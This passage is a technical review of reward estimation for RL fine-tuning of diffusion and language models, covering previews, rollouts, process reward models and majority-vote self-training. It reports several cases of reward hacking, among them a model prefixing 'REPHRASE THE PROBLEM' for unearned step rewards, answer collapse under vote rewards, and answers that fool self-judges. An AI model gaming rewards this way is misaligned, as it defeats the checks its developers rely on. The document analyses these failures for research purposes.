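The matrix ∂x_0/∂x_t describes how the remaining denoising steps transform a change in x_t. Computing the gradient requires differentiating through all those steps, which takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable. Lee and colleagues leave the matrix out and use ∇r(x_0) alone, as if every change reached the finished image unaltered. They present this simplification as a practical substitute, not as the best estimator, and compare it with *score distillation*, which simplifies the gradient in a similar way.

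The two-point model shows how wrong this substitute can be. Under the reward 1 − x², the deterministic sampler takes a sample at x_t = 0.2, t = 0.8 to +1, where the reward gradient is −2. The true gradient is 0, because the later steps still take the sample to +1 after a small change to x_t. The preview's gradient is about −0.12 if we treat the velocity as a constant, much closer to 0 than the finished-image gradient.

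Finished-image gradients are therefore not guaranteed to be more accurate in general. Lee and colleagues found their advantage in experiments with particular image models and rewards. It may depend on how much of a change to a noisy image remains after the later steps.

### Why a biased estimate can still win

In the two-dimensional test described at the start, Lee and colleagues used a mixture of three Gaussians and a linear reward. A partial rollout followed by a preview could beat an unbiased full rollout when samples were scarce. A linear reward has no Jensen gap, so the bias must have had another source, probably the difference between the expected reward and the soft value. A curved reward would have added another error to the preview, and the partial rollout might have lost some of its advantage.

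Experiments with image models show that avoiding the preview's bias has a drawback. Policy gradients based on full rollouts don't have this bias, but the analysis by Lee and colleagues shows that, with a fixed number of rollouts, their estimates are noisiest late in denoising, when previews are most accurate.

Lee and colleagues tested this on TempFlow-GRPO, a method that creates several variants of a noisy image by adding different noise at one step, then completes each variant deterministically and compares the final scores. The method normally creates six variants at each step. When training on Aesthetic Score, they got the best results by increasing the number from four at the first step to ten at the eighth. They used none at the ninth, where the estimates were still too noisy to be useful.

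For GenEval, they did the reverse and put all the variants in the first four steps. This matched the published TempFlow-GRPO score of 0.97 with roughly a fifth of the estimated training compute. The saving is approximate because they did not rerun the original method. PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28 after fine-tuning, while a separate measure of how well images match their prompts improved. Preview errors cannot have caused the small drop in PickScore, because this method uses no previews. Lee and colleagues attribute it to GenEval favouring simple pictures in which its detector can easily recognise the objects.

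Full rollouts and previews may therefore work well together, with rollouts guiding the noisy steps and previews guiding the last ones. Lee and colleagues similarly propose combining estimates based on scores with estimates based on gradients when rewards are differentiable.

### A sharper frozen predictor

A better one-step predictor could also reduce the bias. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called SQDF. The policy denoises a noisy image from a store of earlier samples by one step, and a frozen predictor predicts the finished image from the result. SQDF then computes the reward of the predicted image and updates the policy by backpropagating the reward's gradient through the predictor and that one denoising step, with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model.

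SQDF replaces the ordinary preview with a *consistency model*, a network trained to jump from a noisy image to the end of the deterministic sampling path. Kang and colleagues removed the consistency model and the store of earlier samples in turn, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Aesthetic Score.

| Version | Aesthetic Score | Diversity (DreamSim) | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
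| Ordinary preview instead of consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| No store of earlier samples | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

These diversity figures use a different scale from those for VGG-Flow. The consistency model raised the reward by 0.77 but slightly lowered diversity. Diversity often falls as reward rises, so the table shows that the better predictor made training faster or more effective, but not that it improved the trade-off between reward and diversity. Testing this would require comparing the two versions at the same reward.

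The consistency model may have helped SQDF mainly because the reward model could score its sharp images more reliably than blurred previews. Kang and colleagues instead describe its output as a more accurate estimate of the average finished image. But a network that predicts the end of a deterministic path should produce one sharp image, and SQDF's sampler adds noise, so that image is not the sampler's average outcome.

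SQDF also tests completing the image with DDIM. Two steps worked much better than one, but four made training unstable, which the paper attributes to high-variance gradients. In DenseGRPO, by contrast, using all the remaining steps worked best. DenseGRPO uses the resulting scores only as numbers, whereas SQDF has to differentiate through every completion step. A longer completion can therefore give a more accurate score but a less useful gradient. The poor result for the VGG-Flow variant that solves backwards from the finished image fits this pattern.

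### Which steps lead to reward hacking

SQDF reduces the influence of noisy steps by multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each denoising step that remains. With 50 steps, the first step gets less than 1% of the weight of the last. Without this discount, training was slower at first but eventually reached a higher Aesthetic Score, while diversity and agreement with the prompt fell sharply. Kang and colleagues conclude that the discount reduces the harm from inaccurate predictions and gives early steps less credit because they have little influence on the final image.

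Lee and colleagues dispute the second part of this explanation, because noisy steps often determine the overall content of an image. They note that a version of Flow-GRPO trained only on noisy and intermediate steps outperformed one trained on all steps. They think the discount mainly limits the damage from inaccurate predictions.

The ablation cannot settle this, because removing the discount also strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty. Over 50 steps, the weights add up to about 10 with the discount and 50 without it, so diversity might have fallen simply because the reward had about five times as much total weight. The other methods' results are just as hard to interpret. In Residual ∇-DB, removing the weight that reduces the preview's influence at high noise sped up training but worsened diversity. In VGG-Flow, changing the weight from (1 − t)² to 1 − t also sped up training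 but hardly changed the trade-offs.

Reward hacking can occur even without training on noisy steps. The version of DRaFT that follows the gradient through only the last denoising step produced some of the most severe losses of diversity. Kang and colleagues show images from one such run gradually turning into abstract textures as their Aesthetic Score rises. At the last step the preview is the finished image, so preview errors cannot explain these results. The last step alone can do little to change an image's layout, but all steps share the same weights, so training on it also changes the earlier steps.

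A KL penalty does not always prevent the problem either. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues limited the number of queries to the aesthetic scorer, so each method trained on a learned imitation of it. SEIKO, which follows reward gradients directly and has a KL penalty, reached an Aesthetic Score of 7.80. SQDF, which handled uncertainty in the imitation the same way, reached 7.87. But on ImageReward, which also measures how well an image matches its prompt, SQDF averaged 1.14 and SEIKO averaged −1.69, because SEIKO's images largely no longer matched their prompts.

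A method that scores predicted images can therefore produce less reward hacking than a more direct method. When Kang and colleagues added a KL penalty to DRaFT and varied its strength, SQDF still had the better trade-off on most measures. But SQDF also used a discount and a store of earlier samples, so the comparison does not show that its predictor was responsible for the better trade-off.

### Frozen against live predictors

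None of these experiments compares a frozen predictor with a live one while keeping everything else the same. SQDF's predictor is frozen, whereas VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB predict with the model they are training, but the methods also differ in their penalties, time weights and sources of noisy images. The finished-image test by Lee and colleagues removes the live predictor without replacing it with a frozen one, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from preventing changes to the predictor.

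A direct test would train two copies of the same model with the same reward, penalty, time weights and random seeds. One would make its previews with a frozen copy of the reference model, and the other with its current weights. At regular intervals, the researchers would use each current policy to complete a fixed set of saved noisy images many times, then compare the average final score with the preview's score. If the score of previews made with the current weights rose while the average final score did not, the policy would be improving the prediction without improving the image.

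The frozen predictor would need a second check, because the policy could still move towards noisy images that the predictor overrates. Repeating the comparison on newly generated noisy images would reveal this. Scoring the completions with another reward model and having people judge some of them would help detect reward hacking. If the completions scored higher on the training reward but worse on these other measures, the problem would be the reward model, not the preview.

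## Self-rollouts scored by an outside check

A language model can finish the same partial solution many times, so training can measure the value of unfinished text instead of predicting it. For a math problem with a known answer, the procedure is:

1. Stop a solution partway, at the end of some step.
2. Give the model the problem and the text so far, and sample k completions.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
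4. Use the average score, the *pass rate*, as the value.

Each completion is a random draw from what the model would write next, so its expected score is the true value V. The average of k scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of V for any k. Its variance is V(1 − V)/k. At V = 0.5 and k = 8, the standard error is 0.18, and it shrinks to zero as V approaches 0 or 1.

Three conditions have to hold. First, the completions must come from the policy whose value we want. *ProAct* does not meet this condition, because it has a random player finish the game. Second, the sampling settings must match, including the temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens) and the length limit. A tighter limit cuts off long but sound solutions, which then count as failures. Third, the checker must judge the answers correctly.

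### Rollouts in place of a critic

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO's critic with this estimate. It split each training solution into reasoning steps, sampled nine completions from the start of every step, and credited all the tokens in a step with the change in pass rate. The completions only supplied values, and the update used the original solutions. The expected change in pass rate is the step's true advantage, so this greedy crediting gives a policy gradient that is correct on average, apart from the effects of PPO's normalisation and its limit on policy changes. Greedy crediting can mislead when the values come from previews instead.

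Both value estimates were compared with the true value of each state, approximated from 256 completions. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model gradually improved until 65% of its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, while 70% to 90% of the nine-completion estimates were that close throughout training. Nine completions are less precise than this suggests. If the true pass rate is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. The accurate estimates must therefore come mostly from states where the outcome is nearly certain.

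The critic did much worse at comparing steps. Given five possible next steps from the same state, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training. Yet critics in these experiments explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the true values, which normally indicates a good critic. A critic can do this and still compare steps poorly if most of the variance comes from some problems being easier than others. The policy update depends on much smaller differences between steps within a problem. Bootstrapping did not cause the poor comparisons, because the critics were trained at λ = 1.

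Rollouts made each training step slower but reduced the number of steps needed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a step took 583 seconds instead of 312, but training matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third as many steps and two thirds of the time. The 1.1-billion-parameter model needed a ninth of the steps and a third of the time.

These solutions had at most 1,024 tokens. Nine completions from the start of each step add about 50 times the solution's length if it has 10 equal steps, and about 450 times if it has 100.

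### Cheaper rollouts and better critics

In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) estimate the value at only one point, because they consider the compute needed to estimate it at more points prohibitive for current reasoning models. They cut each solution after 90% of its reasoning, sample eight completions, and use the pass rate as the reward for the whole solution. Each completion is short, so this only about doubles the compute used to generate text.

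Qian and colleagues were concerned that a correct answer can follow from inconclusive reasoning. Among short, correct solutions to hard problems, only 74% of new completions from the 90% mark were also correct, even though the checker was nearly perfect. The original rewards, which they call unreliable, have high variance but no bias. A partial solution with a pass rate of 0.74 earns a reward of 1 in 74% of samples and 0 in the rest, so its average reward is already right. Sampling eight completions reduces that variance.

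The new reward no longer depends on how the original solution ended, so on average the model learns nothing from it about the last 10% of the reasoning. If a solution gets positive credit but ends in a wrong answer, Qian and colleagues replace it with one of the correct completions, which restores some of that training.

They trained Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, and tested it on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. Their method raised accuracy from 89.6% to 95.4%, while GRPO, which gives every token credit based on the solution's final reward, reached 91.5%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the lead over GRPO is about one problem. The researchers also used AIME scores to choose each method's best checkpoint, which probably inflates both results. On a second model, the lead on AIME 2026 was one percentage point. With Nemotron, GRPO scored slightly higher on one coding benchmark.

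Cutting at 25% or earlier made Nemotron worse than before training. Cutting at 99% gave a score of 90.6% on AIME 2026, because the remaining text often already contained the answer.

Critics have improved too. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that reasons in words before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which model is completing it. Given this information, GPT-5 estimated the policy's pass rates with a mean squared error of 0.129. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's actual outcomes had an error of 0.051.

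The reasoning critic picked the best of eight candidate steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% by chance. The policy trained with it averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% using an ordinary critic and 50.2% using GRPO. Each iteration used about 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO. Shan and colleagues did not run VinePPO, so it is unclear whether such a critic works as well as rollouts.

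### A wrong step with a high pass rate

Suppose a model writes "12 × 15 = 170" in the middle of a solution, but in 80% of completions it later notices the mistake and reaches the right answer. The pass rate of 0.8 correctly measures the model's chance of success from that step, but it is misleading as a label of whether the step is correct. Similarly, a correct step may have a pass rate of only 0.1 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

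This matters when pass rates become training data for a *process reward model* (a network that scores individual steps), but not when the only goal of policy-gradient training is a correct final answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced rollout-labelled step rewards in *Math-Shepherd* to avoid paying people to check each step. They had a 7-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution eight times. A step's *soft label* is the fraction of these completions that reach the right answer, and its *hard label* counts the step as good if at least one does. They trained their reward model on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions.

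Hard labels from four completions agreed with hand judgments on 86% of 160 steps from grade-school problems. With more completions, the value estimate improves, but agreement fell because more bad steps counted as good. A hard label counts a step as good if at least one completion succeeds. If the model repairs a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance of that is 59% with four completions and 83% with eight.

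PPO with a reward after each step still raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

### Why rollout labels train worse step checkers

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of the Qwen team tested the labels more thoroughly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of labels, which came from rollouts, a larger language model acting as judge, and humans. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from an existing set of 264,000 samples.

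They tested the resulting checkers on ProcessBench, where a checker must find the first wrong step or conclude that every step is right. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. They also used each checker to choose one of eight solutions and counted how often the chosen answer was right.

| Source of labels | F1, grade-school problems | F1, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average F1 on four datasets | Right answer when choosing from eight |
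|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the cleanest because only the labels differ. Rollout labels worked much better on easy problems than on hard ones. On another set of olympiad problems, the checker trained on rollout labels found the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 41.3% of sound ones. The checker trained on the judge's labels found the first error in 24.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 97.1% of sound ones.

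Random failures probably explain part of the low acceptance rate. Suppose a sound solution has ten steps, each with a true pass rate of 0.3. All eight completions from a given step will fail 5.8% of the time, so if the samples are independent, about 45% of such solutions will get at least one false "wrong" label. Requiring more successes for a "good" label would raise that share. Zhang and colleagues found that the lowest threshold, one success in eight, worked best, even though it labels a mistaken step "good" if a single completion corrects the mistake.

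The ranking of the three methods reversed when the checkers were used to choose among solutions, but the differences were small, and taking the most common answer did better than any of them, at 66.2%. This test counts a solution with a right answer as a success even if its reasoning is faulty, so overlooking the fault doesn't lower a checker's score. On flawed solutions with right answers, a checker trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

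Rollouts were useful for filtering the judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. A checker trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, was as good as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter checker they released was trained on more data, filtered the same way, and has an average F1 of 73.5.

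Later work has taken two approaches. *SCAN* (2025) treats rollout labels as noisy and trains in a way that tolerates the noise. This can help with random failures, but when the model reliably repairs a mistake, the mistaken step is labeled correct every time. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) allocates rollouts adaptively and trains on the pass rates of about 200,000 partial solutions as soft labels. A network trained this way estimates value, even if it is called something else. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also separates the two quantities and cites evidence that they may be unrelated.

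### Measuring progress with a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step rewards need not measure correctness at all. They reward progress, which they define as the change in pass rate when a second policy, the *prover*, completes the solution. The credit for step a in state s is

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a),

where Q^π is the trained policy's own expected final reward after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's pass rate, and α sets the weight of the second term.

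Using the policy as its own prover would only rescale the advantage term already in the policy gradient. A very weak prover fails from almost every state and a very strong one succeeds from almost every state, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

One way to build a prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. If the policy's pass rate is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose two possible steps have pass rates of 0.05 and 0.15. With K = 4, the prover's pass rates are 0.19 and 0.48, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.29. With K = 32, they are 0.81 and 0.99, and the gap shrinks to 0.18. In tests that used progress to guide a search for solutions, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

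In the paper's theory, a prover helps more when its advantages vary widely between the policy's possible steps, and less when they conflict with the policy's own advantages. The second condition matters because a step that helps the prover but not the policy still earns a bonus. The progress term credits each step with only its own change, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply.

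Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the prover's progress and used it to fine-tune Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both sizes of policy, so the prover does not have to be stronger than the policy.

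They also found that the model learned a shortcut when they rewarded each step with the prover's pass rate instead of the change in it. It began every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can still solve the problem after that, so the step earned a high reward without making any progress. Of the four sample solutions in the paper, only one reaches the right answer.

This can happen even when the prover's pass rate is accurate. The earlier pass rate is a baseline, and subtracting it would not change the average update if training covered every possible step. But training samples only a few steps, and Setlur and colleagues explain that the empty step earned a positive reward each time, so the model settled on it before finding anything better.

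### Choosing the best of several steps

Search methods often estimate the pass rates of several steps and continue from the step with the highest estimate. This introduces the maximisation bias described for Q-learning. Suppose four steps all have a true pass rate of 0.5 and each estimate uses eight completions. The highest estimate is about 0.68 on average, so the chosen step's pass rate is overestimated by about 0.18. With 32 completions per step, the overestimate is about 0.09.

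Eight fresh completions from the chosen step remove this bias, as a double estimator does, but the chosen step may still not be the best one. If one step has a true pass rate of 0.6 and the other three have 0.5, choosing from eight completions per step finds the best one only 41% of the time.

VinePPO avoids the bias because it credits every step the policy took, whether its estimate was high or low.

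### When rollout labels go stale

A step's pass rate depends on the model that produced the completions, so it can become outdated as the model trains. For example, if the model learns to repair a certain mistake, pass rates from old rollouts will be too low for every step that contains it. A label that truly measures correctness stays valid, because a step's correctness does not depend on the model.

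VinePPO mostly avoids this by sampling completions with the latest weights in each iteration. It then makes 16 small updates before sampling again, so the values lag slightly. Shan and colleagues keep their critic current by alternating between training it and training the policy.

Stored labels are more vulnerable to changes in the model during training, but a general improvement does little harm. If training raises the pass rate by 0.1 at every state, the gain from each step stays the same. Labels become misleading when training changes which step is better, for example by teaching the model to complete a method it previously could not.

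Wang and colleagues found that their reward model's advantage over majority voting shrank or disappeared after PPO. Before PPO, using the reward model to choose among 256 solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, against 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the reward model gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. On grade-school problems, the reward model's lead fell from 3.2 points to 1.0. They suggest that the original reward model was too weak to judge the improved policy. The policy may also have learned to exploit the reward model's errors, since it was trained against that same model.

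Old values can stay useful for a long time. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, the policy overtook its provers within a few updates, yet the fixed progress predictor kept improving it. They expect updating the prover during training would help more, but did not test this.

### When the checker is wrong

If the checker makes mistakes, the pass rate is an unbiased estimate of how often the checker will accept the answer. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. A state from which the model is right with probability q then has a pass rate of

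q + (1 − q)f = f + (1 − f)q.

If f is the same for all wrong answers, every gain is multiplied by 1 − f, but better steps still score higher. This slows learning without creating a shortcut.

A shortcut appears when the policy can influence f. For example, a checker might accept 5% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of answers that list several candidates, which should count as wrong. A step that leads to an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success then has a pass rate of 0.62, compared with 0.90 for a step that leads to a list. Sampling more completions only makes the 0.90 estimate more precise. Rollouts might even help the policy learn this trick faster, because they credit the exact step that starts it.

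If the goal is sound reasoning, checking only the final answer is not enough, even with a perfect answer key. Zhang and colleagues had people examine solutions with right answers and found faulty reasoning in a substantial share, generally more on harder problems. Qian and colleagues' method lowers the reward for a lucky guess, because fresh completions often contain a different guess, but it gives full reward to faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer every time.

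## Self-rollouts scored by the model itself

Without an answer key, a model can still complete a problem many times, but it must also score the completions itself. The average score then estimates the value only to the extent that the model's scores reflect whether the answers are correct. Three kinds of scoring are common.

- A *majority-vote reward* gives 1 to every completion whose answer matches the most common answer in the group, and 0 to the rest. It measures consistency. If 12 of 16 completions agree, the average reward is 0.75 whether they are right or wrong.
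- A *confidence reward* depends on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. *Self-certainty*, for example, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all tokens and the model's next-token distribution. It measures how strongly the model favours a few continuations over the others.
- A *self-judged reward* is a grade that the model gives after reading the problem and an answer. It measures whether the answer looks right to the model.

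### The vote as a feedback loop

The majority vote depends on the model's current answers, so each update affects the next vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best KL-regularised update from the current policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/α), which is about 1.65 at α = 2.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. After five rounds, the odds of the wrong answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^2.5, or about 18.3, and only 5% of the answers are right. If the right answer starts at 60% instead, the same updates raise accuracy to 95%.

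| Round | Average vote reward in both cases | Accuracy if the majority is wrong | Accuracy if the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 87% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The reward rises identically in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell them apart. When the majority is wrong, the vote's error as a value estimate grows from 0.2 to 0.9. This bias reinforces itself, although the error cannot exceed 1.

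The right answer can win with less than half of the votes. For example, if 40% of answers are right and three different wrong answers have 20% each, five rounds raise accuracy to 89%. Voting therefore works well when a model's wrong answers differ from each other and badly when they are the same.

The loop continues because each round starts from the policy produced by the previous one. With a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, the best policy would multiply the original odds only once, and accuracy in the first case would stop falling at 29%. If α were very small, the factor in even that single multiplication would be very large.

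He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and every update makes it more likely. Under these conditions, though, the increases could shrink and the probability could level off below 1, so the proof is most reliable for full updates like those in the example. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, whether the most likely answer is right or wrong. With small groups of completions, the winner can change by chance. In the 40–60 example, the right answer would win the first vote about 21% of the time with 15 completions.

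### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using a vote over 32 answers per problem, and tested it on separate competition problems. When the training set was 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from past AIME competitions, voting roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy and matched the peak it reached when trained with true answers.

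With DAPO, a set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The peak was about three quarters of the final accuracy from training with true answers. Accuracy also collapsed after more than two passes through the MATH data.

As accuracy fell on DAPO, the vote reward jumped. The model had started writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This shortcut earns the maximum reward on every problem because identical answers always win the vote. The loop for a single question doesn't predict this outcome, since it would push the model towards each problem's own initial majority answer.

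Early stopping preserves the gains. Shafayat and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point with a small set of problems that have known answers. This brings back an outside check but needs far fewer labels than training with true answers.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards based on votes or confidence, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of completions. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates. The model degraded most slowly when the reward was voting or self-certainty.

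The other three rewards failed. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The two rewards for low entropy (next-token distributions that are less spread out) led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Other experiments found similar problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), voting remained stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, and self-certainty collapsed even on that model after about 200 updates. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines with ordinary voting on three Qwen models, while a method that also used votes on rephrased questions stayed stable. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on a question's wording, but probably not a misconception that persists across wordings.

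### What the model already knows

He et al. attribute the timing of collapse to the *model prior*, meaning how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. On 22 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

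Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under vote training generally gained more from later training with true answers, though seven models are too few to establish a general rule. Measuring the time to collapse took less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven with true answers, and it needs labels only to detect the collapse, if at all.

Training on few problems also limited the damage. The model remained stable for 600 updates with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. then chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The votes on those problems soon became entirely wrong, as expected from the feedback loop, yet accuracy improved on two separate sets of competition problems.

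*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for such gains. Every update combines gradients from many problems, and at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The combined update from voting still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them, according to a first-order estimate.

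This works because correct votes push the weights in a shared direction, while wrong votes on different problems mostly push them in unrelated directions. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measuring the cosine between the resulting expected update and the true one. The cosine is 1 when both point the same way. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping about 30% this way reduced it to −0.13.

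The 40–60 example is idealised because it follows one question as if the others had no effect. But the evidence for this defence covers only short training runs. Training Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates raised the accuracy of its most common answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that voting errors from successive updates accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. In an extreme case, the model gives every problem the same answer and the errors do not cancel.

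### Three measures of bias and an ensemble remedy

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, use three measures to describe how self-scoring goes wrong:

- *Reward noise* is the average absolute difference between the reward used and the true reward.
- *Self-feedback bias* is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the reward used and the reward that the policy's own answers would give. An ordinary vote scores 1.
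- *Symmetry bias* compares two ratios. The first is the reward withheld from right answers divided by the undeserved reward given to wrong ones. The second is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number when the errors tilt towards rewarding wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and its wrong answers to each question are all the same. The vote is correct on the first question, but on the second it rewards every wrong answer and no right one. Across both questions, the reward noise is 0.5, the self-feedback bias is 1 and the symmetry bias is 0.4/0.6 − 1, or about −0.33.

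In tests by Tan and colleagues, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from right ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic, using votes to assign rewards, then repeated the training with some rewards corrected. Accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections and 74.8% when they restored all the rewards withheld from right answers. When they instead removed just 30% of the rewards for wrong answers, accuracy was 75.4%, and removing all of them raised it to 96.0%.

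Their remedy, RLER, trains an ensemble, normally two copies of the same model. Both copies answer every problem, and the method averages their answer distributions before taking a vote. It combines the vote with a softer reward equal to each answer's share. When the ensemble is confident, the method relies more on the vote, and when confidence is low, it trains on fewer majority answers. Each copy updates on a different part of the data, and the method then merges their weights into one model.

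Tan and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition problems and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdict | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
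| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| *Co-rewarding* | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble (RLER) | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER came close to training with true answers, but the number of problems the model solved at least once fell slightly from before training. This suggests that RLER mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The ensemble accounts for only part of the gain, because a single model with the combined reward reached 36.0%. On synthetic arithmetic, the best version of RLER reached 71.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best single-model reward and 93.2% with true answers.

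### When answers become more convincing

The poor result for self-judging agrees with an audit in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Zhou also checked the answers against the key, but kept the results out of the training.

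Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge passed on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. The gap therefore widened in the first case because the judge supplied the reward.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy is

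(1 − A) · F − A · M,

where A is the accuracy, F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M is the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − A, since F is at most 1 and M is at least 0. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, close to the measured gap of 0.74.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou required a short format that suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model could reason at length, its initial accuracy on a related set of problems was 0.84, and the gap after training was only 0.09. Even at low accuracy, inflation did not always occur; in a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in three of five training runs.

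After one round of training, other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share accepted by a Llama judge rose from 48% to 57%, and the share accepted by a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%. Even in the most favourable of three runs, the share accepted by all three of Qwen, Llama and Gemma rose from 44% to 55%. Training against all three judges raised that share more, from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

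Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer before grading still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first and accept the proposed answer only if the two matched, this fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the proposed answer throughout. In another test, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer. Using that version as the training reward prevented the inflation but did not raise accuracy.

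This fix requires a judge that can solve the problem. If the judge's answer is independent of the proposed one, it accepts wrong answers no more often than it makes mistakes itself. Zhou's judge could reason at length and solved 93% of the problems, whereas the policy solved about 20% in its restricted format. When Zhou used judges to select the best of 16 solutions to programming problems, having the judge commit to an answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion.

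### Would an ensemble catch these errors?

Zhou's results do not directly refute the ensemble remedy. The judges in Zhou's ensemble grade an answer they can see, so one convincing mistake can mislead them all. In RLER, each model produces its own answers before voting, which is closer to Zhou's successful fix.

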